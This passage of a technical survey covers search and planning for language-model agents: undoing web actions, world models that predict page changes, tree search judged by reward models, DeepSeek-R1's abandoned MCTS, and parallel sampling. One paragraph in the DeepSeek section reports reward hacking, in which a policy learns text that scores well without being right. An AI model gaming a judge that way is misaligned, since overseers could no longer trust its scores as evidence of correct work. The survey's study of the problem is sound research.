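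*POLAR* (2026) describes two mechanisms for undoing steps that an agent has already carried out. SagaLLM has a language model write a compensating action for each step when it plans the work, and runs these in reverse order if something fails. STRATUS divides repairs into short transactions with a checkpoint before each. It keeps a list of executed actions and reverses them if a severity measure indicates that the transaction should not be kept. *POLAR* objects that people can inspect how the actions would be undone only after the actions have run.

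An agent often doesn't need to undo everything. In Zhai and colleagues' method, it goes back to just before the first compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the user's new request. If the traveller switches from Thursday to Friday, the agent can keep what it learned about fares and has to replace only the ticket and whatever followed. In tests that included travel arrangements, this worked about as well as starting over and wasted 14.6 times fewer completed steps. But the tests used simulated tools that came with labels for the four kinds of action, which real websites don't supply.

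Agents without such support seem to recover poorly. *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents*, a 2026 study of two WebArena agents, reports average recovery rates of 0.36 and 0.31. Few research systems support rollback. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found some form of it in 27 of 435 works, including systems that only correct their own memory. Fewer systems could reverse an outside effect, such as a payment.

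Better planning can't undo the effects of an action the agent has already taken. Zhai and colleagues conclude that the tools have to change, for instance by adding a cancellation function to a booking service or moving irreversible steps to the end of a task.

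## Agents that search over outcomes predicted by a language model

To look beyond the payment page, a web agent needs a prediction of what comes next. A language model is an obvious source, since its training text includes many web pages and explanations of how to use them.

### WebDreamer

Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, built a web agent called WebDreamer on this idea. At every page, the agent goes through four steps:

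1. GPT-4o looks at a screenshot and proposes several actions, and a further call filters out the irrelevant ones.
2. For each remaining action, a language model writes a short description of what would change on the page.
3. GPT-4o rates each description on the scale of 0, 0.5 or 1 that Koh and colleagues used for real pages. The program repeats the predictions and ratings and averages the results.
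4. The browser executes the action with the highest average, and the agent starts again from the page that actually comes up.

Only the fourth step reaches the website, so the agent can consider pressing "Buy" without buying anything, and it never needs to go back. In one example from an online shop, the agent compares clicking "Office Products", clicking "Electronics" and typing "Disk" into a text box. The prediction for "Electronics" gets the best score, 0.8, so the agent clicks that link.

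Gu and colleagues compared WebDreamer with an agent that acts directly and with Koh and colleagues' tree search.

| Benchmark | Acting directly | WebDreamer | Tree search on the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisualWebArena (233 tasks) | 17.6% | 23.6% | 26.2% |
| Online-Mind2Web (100 tasks) | 26.0% | 37.0% | not possible |
| Mind2Web-Live (104 tasks) | 20.2% | 25.0% | not possible |

On VisualWebArena, searching over predicted outcomes improved results about two thirds as much as tree search did. The other two benchmarks use live websites, which the researchers could not reset between branches. The samples are small, and the gain on Mind2Web-Live is five tasks.

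Some of the improvement could come from having several actions to choose from rather than from the predictions. To check this, Gu and colleagues removed the second step and had GPT-4o rate the proposed actions directly. On the shopping tasks, this performed slightly better than acting directly but much worse than the full system, so the descriptions helped.

The benefit also depends on the language model. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World-Model-Augmented Web Agents with Action Correction*, rebuilt WebDreamer with Qwen3-VL-Plus, a newer model from Alibaba. On the same 233 VisualWebArena tasks, it scored 22.7%, the same as the model acting directly. On Online-Mind2Web, it scored 14.7%, compared with 12.7% for the model acting directly. With GLM-4.5V, another newer model, the gain was much larger, from 21.4% to 33.9%, but this test had only 56 tasks.

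Shen and colleagues also point out that WebDreamer has to execute one of its candidate actions even when all of them are bad. Their own agent sends the judge's criticisms back to the policy, which then proposes new actions. The policy can also query the world model for guidance before proposing actions. With these changes, the agent solved about four more tasks than WebDreamer on each benchmark.

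### Models trained to predict changes on a page

A general language model may be able to describe a typical online shop but not predict what a particular button does. Chae, Kim and colleagues tested this on 100 tasks from WebArena in *Web Agents with World Models* (2024). They showed four language models a page, an action and two possible next pages: the real one and a similar page from the same session. On average, the models picked the real page 54.75% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

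Accurate predictions would have helped, however. GPT-4o picked the right action out of ten 53% of the time, and 73% of the time when it also saw the real page that each action led to. It still chose wrongly in more than a quarter of cases, so the judge would make many errors even with a perfect world model.

Chae and colleagues therefore trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, as a world model. They had an agent attempt 870 invented tasks on the WebArena sites and recorded about 14,000 steps. A page written out as text takes about 4,000 tokens (pieces of words), and most of it stays the same after a click. A program therefore compared the pages before and after each action and listed what had been added, deleted or updated. Another language model turned each list into a short description, which the world model learned to predict.

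On all 812 WebArena tasks, choosing actions with these predictions raised GPT-4o's success from 12.8% to 16.6%. To find out what had helped, Chae and colleagues ran four versions on 200 tasks with the smaller GPT-4o mini as the policy:

| What the judge sees for each action | Success |
|---|---|
| The action only | 18.0% |
| A prediction by GPT-4o mini, without training | 17.5% |
| A trained prediction of the whole next page | 14.5% |
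| A trained prediction of the changes | 22.0% |

The agent solved seven fewer tasks with predictions of the whole page than with no predictions. Predicting changes gave an advantage of eight tasks, which is small enough to be partly luck.

Chae and colleagues also sorted 50 wrong predictions by type. In 42%, the prediction included something that did not exist, such as a product the shop did not sell. Another 26% were wrong about how a page element works. For example, the model predicted that a search box would find the right item when the old search text was still in it. A further 24% were correct but too vague to be useful.

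Predicting products that don't exist is probably the most harmful error, because the judge will rank a click higher if it seems to lead to exactly the item the user wants. The search compares only a handful of candidates, so it has fewer chances to exploit such errors than robot planning does.

A larger training set can make a small world model about as useful as GPT-4o. To train Dreamer-7B, Gu and colleagues collected 3.1 million examples by having a program click and type more or less at random on websites. A vision-language model described what changed after each action. With Dreamer-7B as its world model, WebDreamer scored 21.9% on VisualWebArena, 35.0% on Online-Mind2Web and 24.0% on Mind2Web-Live, at most two percentage points below its scores with GPT-4o. With the same 7-billion-parameter model before this training, WebDreamer scored 17.2% on VisualWebArena, no better than acting directly.

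### Models that simulate whole environments

*WebWorld* (Xiao, Tu and colleagues, 2026) also predicts whole pages, but uses far more training data. Its models, with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, were trained on 1.06 million recordings, most of them from real websites. They mainly predict the next page as an accessibility tree, a text listing of its headings, links, buttons and fields, and can use up to 30 earlier steps to do so.

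For the lookahead test, GPT-4o proposed actions on MiniWoB++, a collection of short web tasks, and a judge chose among the predicted pages.

| World model | Judge | Success |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 64.3% |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o, rating pages singly | 63.8% |
| GPT-5 | GPT-4o, comparing pairs | 64.5% |
| WebWorld | GPT-4o, rating pages singly | 64.8% |
| WebWorld | GPT-4o, comparing pairs | 65.5% |
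| WebWorld | GPT-5, comparing pairs | 67.5% |

The largest improvement came from replacing the judge. Using MCTS instead of a one-step comparison gave 65.4%, so deeper search made no difference. The score without lookahead has a standard error of 1.9 percentage points, so even the best result could be partly due to chance.

Xiao and colleagues conclude that such a model is more valuable for producing training data. They had agents carry out tasks inside WebWorld and used 8,000 of these simulated runs to fine-tune two small policies. On WebArena, the success rate of Qwen3-8B rose from 9.8% to 20.7% and that of Qwen3-14B from 15.1% to 24.3%. These policies were initially much weaker than GPT-4o, so they had more room to improve, but the improvement required no extra prediction at decision time.

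WebWorld also tends to predict that an action will have its intended result. If it predicts success for every candidate action, the judge has little basis for choosing among them. In training, the same bias could reinforce careless actions by predicting that they succeed.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Team, extends prediction to seven kinds of environment: websites, web search, command-line terminals, software projects, Android phones, desktop computers and external tools. Its models, with 35 and 397 billion parameters, were trained on more than 10 million recorded interactions. Given the history and the next action, they reason at length and then predict what the environment would return, such as the error message from a Python program that runs out of memory.

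The Qwen Team uses these predictions in two ways during training. The model can simulate the environment used to train a policy, and learning to predict can prepare a model for later training as an agent. The simulator can produce situations that are rare in practice, such as a disk filling up during an installation. The team reports that training in simulated environments gave larger gains than training only in real ones.

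*Qwen-AgentWorld* also argues that an agent able to predict feedback before acting can in principle do at least as well as one that cannot. This would be true of an agent that knew when to ignore its predictions, but the agents described above did not always know, since whole-page predictions reduced success in Chae and colleagues' experiment.

### Predictions that tell actions apart

An agent choosing between two actions needs to know how their outcomes differ. A model that learns to predict the whole next page is trained mostly on text that every outcome shares, such as the menu and the footer. *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) proposes training a model directly on the differences.

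This requires examples of different actions taken from the same page. To find them, the researchers took 2,839 recorded sessions on the WebArena sites and merged pages that appeared in more than one. Where agents had taken different actions from the same page, the recordings show what each action led to. This gave 7,730 decision points and 30,920 pairs of outcomes.

Training on one pair works as follows:

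1. The world model sees the task, the history, the current page and one of the two actions, and writes a prediction in its own words.
2. A judge, the language model Qwen3-32B, sees this prediction and both resulting pages in random order. It does not see the task, the current page or the action.
3. The judge picks the page that fits the prediction better. The world model earns a reward of 1 if this is the page that its action really led to, and 0 otherwise, plus a bonus of up to 0.4 for using the required output format.

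The world model, fine-tuned from Qwen3-8B, generates eight predictions for each example. Training makes the predictions with above-average rewards more likely. The real pages appear only as options for the judge, so training doesn't teach the model to copy them or set how detailed its predictions must be.

In one example from a forum site, the action opens a drop-down menu for choosing where to post. The new model predicted that the menu would expand and show the available forums. Dreamer-7B predicted that the website would submit the post, which is what a different button does. WebWorld wrote out the page from the top, starting with its navigation links.

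The researchers then measured how often the judge identified the right page on held-out pairs, where guessing gives 50%.

| World model | Matching accuracy |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B trained to reproduce pages, on the same data | 47.8% |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% |
| Qwen3-8B before training | 62.9% |
| WebWorld, 8 billion parameters | 70.2% |
| Dreamer-7B | 74.5% |
| Qwen3-8B trained by matching | 80.8% |

Training Qwen3-8B to reproduce pages made its predictions useless for this test, while training it by matching improved them considerably. WebWorld shows that predicting whole pages can work with much more data, so the 47.8% figure is probably due to both the small training set and the method.

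The test favours the new model because the held-out pairs come from the same five websites as the model's training data, and the same judge scored both. The model's lead over Dreamer-7B shrank from 6.3 percentage points to 4.4 with GPT-4o as the judge, and to 3.2 with Llama 3.1 70B. It still led with both of these judges, so it has not merely learned to suit the original one.

A prediction can identify the right page but omit what the agent needs to choose an action. Suppose the flight-booking agent compares "change flight" with "cancel booking". If the model predicts only the heading of each page, the judge can match each prediction to its page, but the agent still doesn't know which option carries a $60 fee. The training doesn't reward the model for mentioning the fee. MuZero's model, by contrast, has to predict rewards and values and can discard other information.

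The instructions also require the world model to commit to one specific prediction. If "change flight" has several possible results, the agent receives only one of them. WebDreamer's repeated predictions can cover several outcomes, although they take more compute.

### How much comes from prediction

The same researchers also tested the predictions as input to a process reward model, a learned verifier that scores individual steps rather than final results. Each example in their benchmark, WebPRMBench, contains one preferred action and four worse ones. A process reward model based on Qwen2.5-7B ranked the preferred action first in 55.8% of cases without predictions, 67.6% with WebWorld's predictions and 72.7% with the new model's.

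Such a verifier can also be improved without predictions. WebArbiter, a process reward model of similar size, reached 74.6% on this benchmark without predicted pages. It was trained to reason about the candidates from explicit principles before choosing one. Nobody has reported whether adding predictions would improve it further.

The final test used complete tasks from WebArena-Lite, with GPT-4o as the policy and as the judge that chooses between actions.

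| Agent | Success | Tasks solved (of 165) |
|---|---|---|
| Takes its first proposal | 13.9% | 23 |
| Chooses among five proposals | 21.8% | 36 |
| Chooses among five with predicted outcomes | 28.5% | 47 |

Having five proposals to choose from therefore added 13 tasks, and the predictions added another 11. Comparing only the first and last rows would attribute all 24 to the world model, more than twice its actual contribution. Some of the 11 tasks, out of 165, could also be due to chance. It is unclear how much of this gain depends on the new training method, because *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* does not report results on complete tasks with WebWorld or Dreamer-7B.

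GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the best systems now solve more than 70% of the tasks in the full WebArena benchmark. The effect of these predictions on current frontier agents is untested. A world model may add less to a stronger policy, which may already propose the right action first and foresee obvious consequences. But a stronger policy may also make better use of the predictions, as GPT-5 did when it replaced GPT-4o as the judge in WebWorld's test.

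### How far ahead to predict

Most of these agents predict a single step. When Gu and colleagues had WebDreamer predict two or three, its success rate was lower than with one step, though still higher than when acting directly. To look two steps ahead, the model has to generate the second action as well as both pages. It tended to generate actions that would finish the task even if the predicted page did not offer them. All the predicted outcomes then looked successful, so the judge could no longer distinguish good first actions from bad ones.

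In *Imagine-then-Plan* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the agent chooses at each step how many steps ahead to imagine, K, which may be zero. The policy and a trained world model then produce K imagined actions and their results. The agent reviews this sequence for progress and possible problems, then chooses its real action. Because it imagines only one sequence at a time, the method is closer to rehearsing a plan than to searching over several.

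The method was compared with direct action and with RAP, an earlier method that runs MCTS using one language model as both policy and world model. The table gives success rates with Qwen3-8B as the policy, without further training.

| Environment | Acting directly | RAP | Imagine-then-Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks in text) | 19.3% | 28.6% | 41.4% |
| ScienceWorld (simulated experiments, new tasks) | 8.6% | 27.1% | 19.9% |
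| WebShop | 18.6% | 12.4% | 25.3% |

On WebShop, the tree search did worse than acting directly with all three language models tested. This suggests that searching over a language model's predictions can hurt performance when the model hasn't been trained on the environment, but the search helped in the other two environments and did best on ScienceWorld. The comparison with Imagine-then-Plan is also uneven, because its world model had learned from expert demonstrations and recorded attempts in each environment.

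In a second version, the policy learns when to look ahead. The researchers started from expert demonstrations, which show the right action a* for a situation s but not how much lookahead it calls for. For each situation they chose the number of steps k that maximises

log p(a* | s, k predicted steps) − λk

The first term is larger when the predicted steps make the policy more likely to choose the expert's action. The second is a penalty for each predicted step. After learning to imitate these choices, the agent trained in the environment, where each predicted step reduced its reward by λ and each real step reduced it by a fixed amount.

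This version solved 88.6% of ALFWorld tasks with Qwen3-8B, compared with 70.7% for a policy that only imitated the experts. Without the final practice stage, it solved 71.4%, so nearly all of the gain depended on practice, which the imitating policy did not get. Liu and colleagues say that practice teaches the agent when to use the world model, but practice could also have improved the policy's ordinary choices.

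The tests with a fixed number of steps are easier to interpret. On ALFWorld, the predicted states became less factually accurate with each step, and success peaked at three steps. The adaptive version did better than every fixed-step version and used fewer tokens. It also beat a version that chose the number of steps at random, so the benefit did not come only from varying that number.

### When text predictions hold up

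Predicting three steps ahead was useful in ALFWorld, but only one step was useful on live websites. This is probably because ALFWorld is small and regular, so opening a fridge always has the same kind of result, and because its world model had been trained on that environment. This training mattered more than model size. When DeepSeek-V3.2, which is much larger but had not been trained on ALFWorld, was the world model for the version without policy training, success was lower than with the trained 8-billion-parameter models.

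Such training may not carry over to new settings. In *From Word to World* (2025), Yixia Li and colleagues asked whether language models can serve as world models of text environments. According to Xiao and colleagues, Li's 8-billion-parameter model learned from about 70,000 recordings of benchmark tasks, in a simplified text format, and made its predictions from the full history. On WebWorld's own benchmark, it scored 7.0% for factual accuracy, Chae and colleagues' model scored 11.1%, and WebWorld's 8-billion-parameter model scored 70.1%. Xiao and colleagues attribute the two low scores to a mismatch in output format rather than a lack of ability, so these scores are weak evidence of how well the two models predict on the tasks they were built for.

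How much predictions help also depends on the content of the page. In Chae and colleagues' experiments with GPT-4o mini, predictions helped least on the shopping site, where success rose from 18.8% to 19.3%. On the map site it rose from 11.6% to 22.3%. Chae and colleagues suggest that the shop was harder because product search results vary widely with the query. Training Dreamer-7B on 25,000 extra examples from a Reddit-like forum did not improve its results there, although the same treatment helped on classified ads and shopping. Gu and colleagues think the forum's long, dense pages were too hard for a small model to read.

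In the flight-booking example, a world model can probably predict that clicking "change flight" opens a list of dates, but it can't predict from training on web pages whether a seat is left on Thursday. The agent has to load the list to find out.

### Cost at equal compute

Predicting outcomes is much faster than running tree search on the site itself. Gu and colleagues measured the average time per task on the three VisualWebArena sites, using GPT-4o throughout.

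| Site | Acting directly | WebDreamer | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified ads | 68 s | 184 s | 749 s |
| Forum | 84 s | 234 s | 972 s |
| Shop | 88 s | 179 s | 786 s |

Tree search took more than four times as long as WebDreamer, mainly because of resets and repeated actions. Chae and colleagues found a similar difference on WebArena, where their agent took 140 seconds and tree search took 748. Their agent's model fees were also 6.8 times lower, but they attribute this to the screenshots that tree search sent to GPT-4o.

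WebDreamer still took two to three times as long as an agent that acts directly. A fair comparison would give the direct agent the same amount of computation, which it could use to reason longer or consider more proposals, but none of these studies reports one for complete web tasks. The closest tests have the agent choose among the same proposals with and without predictions. Predictions added four percentage points in Chae and colleagues' test and almost seven on WebArena-Lite, but the agent also used more computation with predictions in both tests.

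More judging might have brought a similar gain, as it did in Koh and colleagues' tree search, which had no world model. It would be useful to compare WebDreamer with an agent that takes the compute WebDreamer uses for prediction and uses it to judge the proposed actions further.

Search adds less computation when the model is smaller and its predictions are shorter, which makes it easier to justify. The model trained by matching generates about 92 tokens per prediction and WebWorld about 413, so evaluating five candidates per step takes roughly 460 tokens with the matching model and 2,060 with WebWorld. Training the matching model took 390 GPU-hours, compared with 1,568 for WebWorld's 8-billion-parameter version. Both models still have to process the current page, which can be far longer than the prediction.

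## Search over a language model's own reasoning

When a language model works through a problem in writing, no world model is needed to predict the result of its next step. If it has written three lines of a calculation and adds a fourth, the new state is all four lines. A program can also delete the fourth line and try another without changing anything outside the computer. Text therefore provides the next state, a way to return to an earlier state, and trials without risk, which are three of the five things that a simulator provides in Go. It doesn't provide the other two, a complete list of possible steps and an evaluation of the result.

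Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025), in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, put this formally. If s is the text so far and a is the new step, the next state is s ⊕ a, where ⊕ means joining the two. A finished solution earns a reward r of 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. The value of an unfinished solution is

v(s) = r(s) + max v(s ⊕ a)

where the maximum runs over all possible next steps. So v is 1 if some continuation reaches a correct solution, and 0 if none does. Joining two pieces of text is trivial, but computing v would mean trying every continuation and recognising the correct answer among them. The world model is exact, and the value function is missing.

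When a language model searches over its own written reasoning, each new state is just the existing text plus the next step, so a failed search can't be due to errors in a world model. Experiments in this setting therefore show how much the results depend on the judge that scores the steps. Web agents lack both an accurate world model and a reliable judge.

This holds only while the reasoning stays in the text. Li (2025), in *A Survey on LLM Test-Time Compute via Search*, points out that once a step calls an outside tool, the result may be unpredictable and the step impossible to reverse.

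### Tree of Thoughts and RAP

In 2023, Shunyu Yao and colleagues introduced Tree of Thoughts, in which a language model proposes several next steps, rates the partial solutions they lead to, and continues from the best ones. One of their tests was the Game of 24, where the player uses arithmetic to make 24 from four numbers. Given 4, 9, 10 and 13, the model can write 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10, and then (10 − 4) × 4 = 24. GPT-4 solved 4% of these puzzles when it wrote a single chain of reasoning and 74% with Tree of Thoughts. The game suits the method because a partial solution is easy to judge once only two or three numbers remain.

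In RAP, the MCTS method from the same year, each action on a mathematical word problem is a smaller question that the model generates, and the next state includes the model's answer. Li classes this transition as unpredictable because the model may answer the same question differently each time. The world model here answers the question rather than predicting something about an outside environment.

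In both methods, the same language model proposes and evaluates the steps, so whatever causes it to make a mistake may also cause it to approve that mistake.

### How accurate the judge has to be

*When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?* (Chen, White and colleagues, 2024) measures how good a judge has to be for tree search to be worthwhile. It compares tree search with reranking, also called best-of-N, which samples several complete answers and returns the one with the highest score. The language model CodeLlama-13B wrote database queries for two collections of questions, Spider and Bird, and short Python programs for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

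The first experiment simulated judges of different accuracy. A program computed the correct score for each candidate, then reversed a fixed share of the scores at random. When the judge was right at most 80% of the time, tree search did worse than reranking on all three collections. At 90%, tree search improved sharply and began to outperform reranking.

A likely reason is that tree search uses the judge more often. Suppose a search must choose the right branch five times in a row. A judge that is right 90% of the time gets all five right in 59% of cases, but with 80% accuracy this falls to 33%. A real search can return to a branch it passed over, but Chen and colleagues found that once a wrong partial program had a high score, the search hardly explored anything else.

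They then used language models as judges, which did badly at first. In half of a sample of 50 misjudged pairs from Bird, CodeLlama-13B had given the higher score to a query that did not run. Executing each query and showing the judge the result raised its accuracy on Bird from 49.4% to 79.6%, where accuracy is the share of pairs in which the correct program gets the higher score. For each collection, the table shows the final success rates with the improved judge that was best for reranking and with a perfect judge.

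| Task | Judge | Reranking | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | Fine-tuned CodeLlama-13B | 70.3% | 67.5% |
| Spider | Perfect | 71.0% | 76.2% |
| Bird | Fine-tuned CodeLlama-13B | 23.7% | 21.7% |
| Bird | Perfect | 27.0% | 29.3% |
| GSM8K | GPT-3.5 | 47.6% | 51.0% |
| GSM8K | Perfect | 64.1% | 73.0% |

Only the gain on Spider with a perfect judge was statistically significant. With the fine-tuned judge, tree search took 266 seconds on a Bird question, compared with 16 seconds for reranking. Tree search was so slow that Chen and colleagues ran it on only 100 of the 500 GSM8K problems.

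The 90% figure is not a general threshold. On Spider, GPT-3.5 was 90.0% accurate as a judge, and tree search still scored one point below reranking. Chen and colleagues measured accuracy on a fixed set of programs, whereas a search keeps producing new ones, some of which may mislead the judge. The models are also old. GPT-4 Turbo was already 93.8% accurate on GSM8K in 2024, but Chen and colleagues left it out of the full runs because of its cost.

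### A judge trained on single steps

A process reward model might do better, since it is trained to score unfinished solutions. Cinquin and colleagues tested one on 23 collections of mathematical problems. The policy was Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a small mathematics model, and the judge was the process reward model its developers built to accompany it.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best of 8 complete solutions, by the score of the last step | 72.7% |
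| Beam search (keeps the 4 best partial solutions at each step) | 71.9% |
| Most common answer among 8 solutions | 71.4% |
| MCTS | 71.2% |
| Best-first search | 46.0% |
| At least one of 8 solutions correct | 79.8% |

Neither beam search nor MCTS differed significantly from the best of 8, although both generated much more text. The last row shows what a perfect judge could have achieved with the same eight solutions. In about 7% of problems, the policy produced a correct solution but the judge chose a wrong one.

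The judge's scores became less reliable further from the end. The correlation between score and correctness was about 0.5 near the final step and about 0.37 ten steps earlier. Tree search has to rely on these early scores, while best-of-8 can ignore them. MCTS probably held up because Cinquin and colleagues' version continues each trial to a finished solution and backs up only the final score. Best-first search, which Koh and colleagues used on websites, chooses each continuation by its intermediate score. Here it stopped at the first finished solution, so it never compared finished solutions.

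Cinquin and colleagues also tried a method that searches harder for high-scoring steps by sampling candidates for the next step until the expected improvement in the score falls below a set threshold. Its best version reached 71.4%, significantly below the best of 8. Raising the number of candidates from 6 to 20 in a simpler step-by-step search did not help either. The judge did better on the two collections it had been trained on than on the others, so broader training might improve the results. The study used only one pair of 7-billion-parameter models, and a stronger judge could change the ranking.

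### Chess with a well-trained judge

A language model can learn a good value function for chess. In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) trained MAV, a 2.7-billion-parameter model, on board positions written as text. Given a position and a move, MAV writes out the new position, the legal moves and an estimate of the winning chances after each. Its chess training data contained 3.1 billion positions and 54.3 billion move values computed by the chess program Stockfish.

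In what Schultz and colleagues call external search, a separate program runs MCTS and gets everything it needs from MAV instead of a game engine. This works because MAV's output almost always follows the rules. Even on randomly generated boards unlike any real game, its best move was legal 99.6% of the time and its updated position was correct just as often. If its output has the wrong format, the search assigns that branch a value of minus infinity so that it avoids it.

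| Simulations per move | Estimated Elo rating | Average time per search |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,923 | – |
| 100 | 2,988 | 40 s |
| 250 | 3,088 | 114 s |
| 500 | 3,131 | 187 s |
| 1,000 | 3,157 | 378 s |
| 2,000 | 3,209 | 729 s |

Stockfish at its strongest setting, with two seconds per move, was rated 3,474 on the same scale. Schultz and colleagues tied the scale to ratings from fast games. MAV would lose such games on time because it needs 12 minutes for a search, so its ratings reflect the quality of its moves, not the results it could achieve in those games.

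Search added 286 Elo points to MAV, compared with 2,130 for AlphaGo Zero. The games differ, and MAV was already very strong without search, partly because Stockfish had searched every training position for at least a second. MAV's value function therefore imitates a program that has the rules built in and looks ahead. Schultz and colleagues acknowledge that their approach needs such a program to label the data, and that nobody knows how to design a good value function for general conversation.

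A version of MAV trained for internal search writes out the search tree as one long text. It lists its best moves, writes the position after each, evaluates the replies, and passes the values back to the first move. It learned to do this through further training on a mixture that was 40% written-out search trees. In one position, the model first ranked a move to d6 highest. After writing out the continuations of its top three moves, it switched to a capture on g6, the only winning move.

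The model produced a tree of the requested shape in 99.6% of 5,980 positions. Its rating rose steadily as it wrote larger trees, up to four moves wide and two levels deep. These ratings are not directly comparable with those in the table, because Schultz and colleagues stopped these games as soon as one side had a decisive advantage. The model had not learned to finish won games quickly and sometimes moved its pieces aimlessly.

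### Why MCTS did not scale for DeepSeek

General reasoning has no equivalent of Stockfish to provide the values. The Chinese company DeepSeek tried to have a language model learn them the way AlphaZero does, and its paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the failure. The researchers prompted the model to mark its reasoning steps with tags and used MCTS, guided by a pretrained value model, to find answers. They then trained the policy and the value model on the results and repeated the process.

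The number of possible texts was one obstacle. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens could write 10⁵⁰ different ten-token steps, compared with AlphaZero's 4,672 chess moves. The policy gives almost no probability to most of these steps, which are nonsense, but many sensible ones remain. The researchers limited how far each node could be extended, and the search then sometimes got stuck in local optima.

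The value model was the other obstacle. It guides every step of the search, so its errors directly affect the text the policy learns from. The researchers found it hard to train a value model precise enough for it and the policy to keep improving each other. They regard this mutual improvement as the core of AlphaGo's success.

They also had three objections to process reward models. First, it is hard to define a single step in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct, because automatic labels may be poor and human labels are too expensive at scale. Third, a policy trained against a learned judge will learn to produce text that scores well without being right. This is called reward hacking, and it is model exploitation that happens during training.

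DeepSeek's account is brief and gives no scores for these attempts. The researchers say that their failures don't prove the methods can't work, and that MCTS with a pretrained value model can improve answers after training. Others have continued to try. *DeepSearch* (2025) uses MCTS during training and cuts the text into 256-token pieces, up to 64 per solution, so that it doesn't have to define a step. Longer pieces made the tree narrower and less likely to contain a correct solution.

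DeepSeek instead used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward, and rewarded only the result. For each question the model writes 16 solutions, and a program checks the final answers. Each solution then gets an advantage, the amount by which training should encourage it:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the 16) / standard deviation of the 16 rewards

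Suppose that 4 of the 16 solutions are correct, each worth a reward of 1. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct solution gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The group average shows how hard the question is for the current model, which is part of what a value function would estimate. Nothing has to judge an unfinished solution. (The full reward also includes a term for using the required format.)

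With this method, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the first version of the model, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. But the method requires training questions whose answers a program can check exactly, and the model has no such check when it answers a new question.

### Does long reasoning amount to search?

As training progressed, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's solutions grew from hundreds to thousands of tokens. The model increasingly checked earlier steps and tried alternative approaches, and it used the word "wait" much more often. The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning encourages search within the text. On this view, the model has learned to propose a step, judge it, and go back if it looks wrong, all within one answer, whereas Tree of Thoughts uses a separate program to run this process.

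On problems from mathematics competitions held in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 wrote fewer than 7,000 tokens of reasoning for easy problems and more than 18,000 for the hardest, as a search would if it continued until it found a solution. Across all the problems, it solved 61.8% and used an average of 8,793 tokens. GPT-4o, which does not reason at length, solved 24.7% and used an average of 711. Taking the most common of 16 GPT-4o answers used about 11,400 tokens per problem, more than DeepSeek-R1, but hardly improved GPT-4o's result. So the extra text seems to help more when later parts can build on earlier ones.

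The model also doesn't seem to have merely copied this behaviour from the output of other reasoning models. DeepSeek applied the same training to Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out before the first such model, OpenAI's o1. The retrained model scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for the standard version. Internal search in chess shows that a language model can carry out a real tree search in text when its training data contains examples.

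A model that writes text resembling a search may not actually be searching, because nothing forces it to keep a record of the branches it has tried, compare them or return to the best one. Schultz and colleagues cite studies in which written reasoning did not match how a model had reached its decision, and others in which models improved on some problems just by producing meaningless filler tokens. Some of the benefit of long reasoning could therefore come from the additional computation, regardless of what the model writes.

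Any search the model does is also unsystematic. DeepSeek's researchers report that the model sometimes gets trapped in a wrong line of reasoning. It solved 79.8% of the AIME problems in a single attempt and 90.0% in at least one of 64 attempts. Repeated attempts would help less if the model reliably abandoned wrong lines of reasoning. *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (2025) found a similar weakness in a game where players combine elements to discover new ones. DeepSeek-R1 came close to human performance, but it tried more new combinations that failed than either people or o1 did.

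The skill may also depend on model size. In DeepSeek's early experiments with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters, answers became longer but repetitive, and accuracy did not improve. The Qwen experiment shows that a 7-billion-parameter model can benefit if it has already specialised in mathematics. These results are more consistent with reinforcement learning teaching models useful parts of search, such as checking and backtracking, than with it teaching them a complete search algorithm.

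### AlphaProof and exact verdicts

AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind announced in 2024, writes proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a program can check every step exactly. Lean also serves as a simulator, because it returns what remains to be proved after each step. DeepMind could therefore use AlphaZero's training loop and train the network on proofs that its own search had found.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, and a separate geometry system solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, enough for a silver medal. Some solutions took up to three days, while human contestants had two 4.5-hour sessions.

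AlphaProof still needs a learned policy and a learned value function, because there are infinitely many possible proof steps. But errors in either only waste time, since Lean rejects incorrect proofs, whereas an error in DeepSeek's value model could let a bad solution into the training data. Lean doesn't check whether a formal statement means the same as the original problem, though, and people translated the Olympiad problems by hand. Most tasks people give a language model have no such formal translation.

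### Many attempts in parallel

Parallel sampling relies least on a judge. The model writes many complete solutions independently, and a program selects one at the end. If the program takes the most common answer, a method known as majority voting or self-consistency, it needs no judge. With 64 attempts per problem, majority voting raised DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 79.8% to 86.7%. A perfect judge could have reached 90.0%, so voting achieved about two thirds of the possible gain.

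Choosing among attempts with a learned scoring function can work better than voting. When OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, it reported scores on the same competition of 74% with one attempt per problem, 83% with a majority vote of 64 attempts, and 93% when a learned scoring function chose among 1,000 attempts. OpenAI did not describe the scoring function. Google said in 2025 that the Deep Think mode of its Gemini models explores many ideas in parallel and can revise or combine them before it answers. Companies rarely publish how many attempts their systems make or how they choose among them, so outsiders often can't tell how much of a published score comes from selection.

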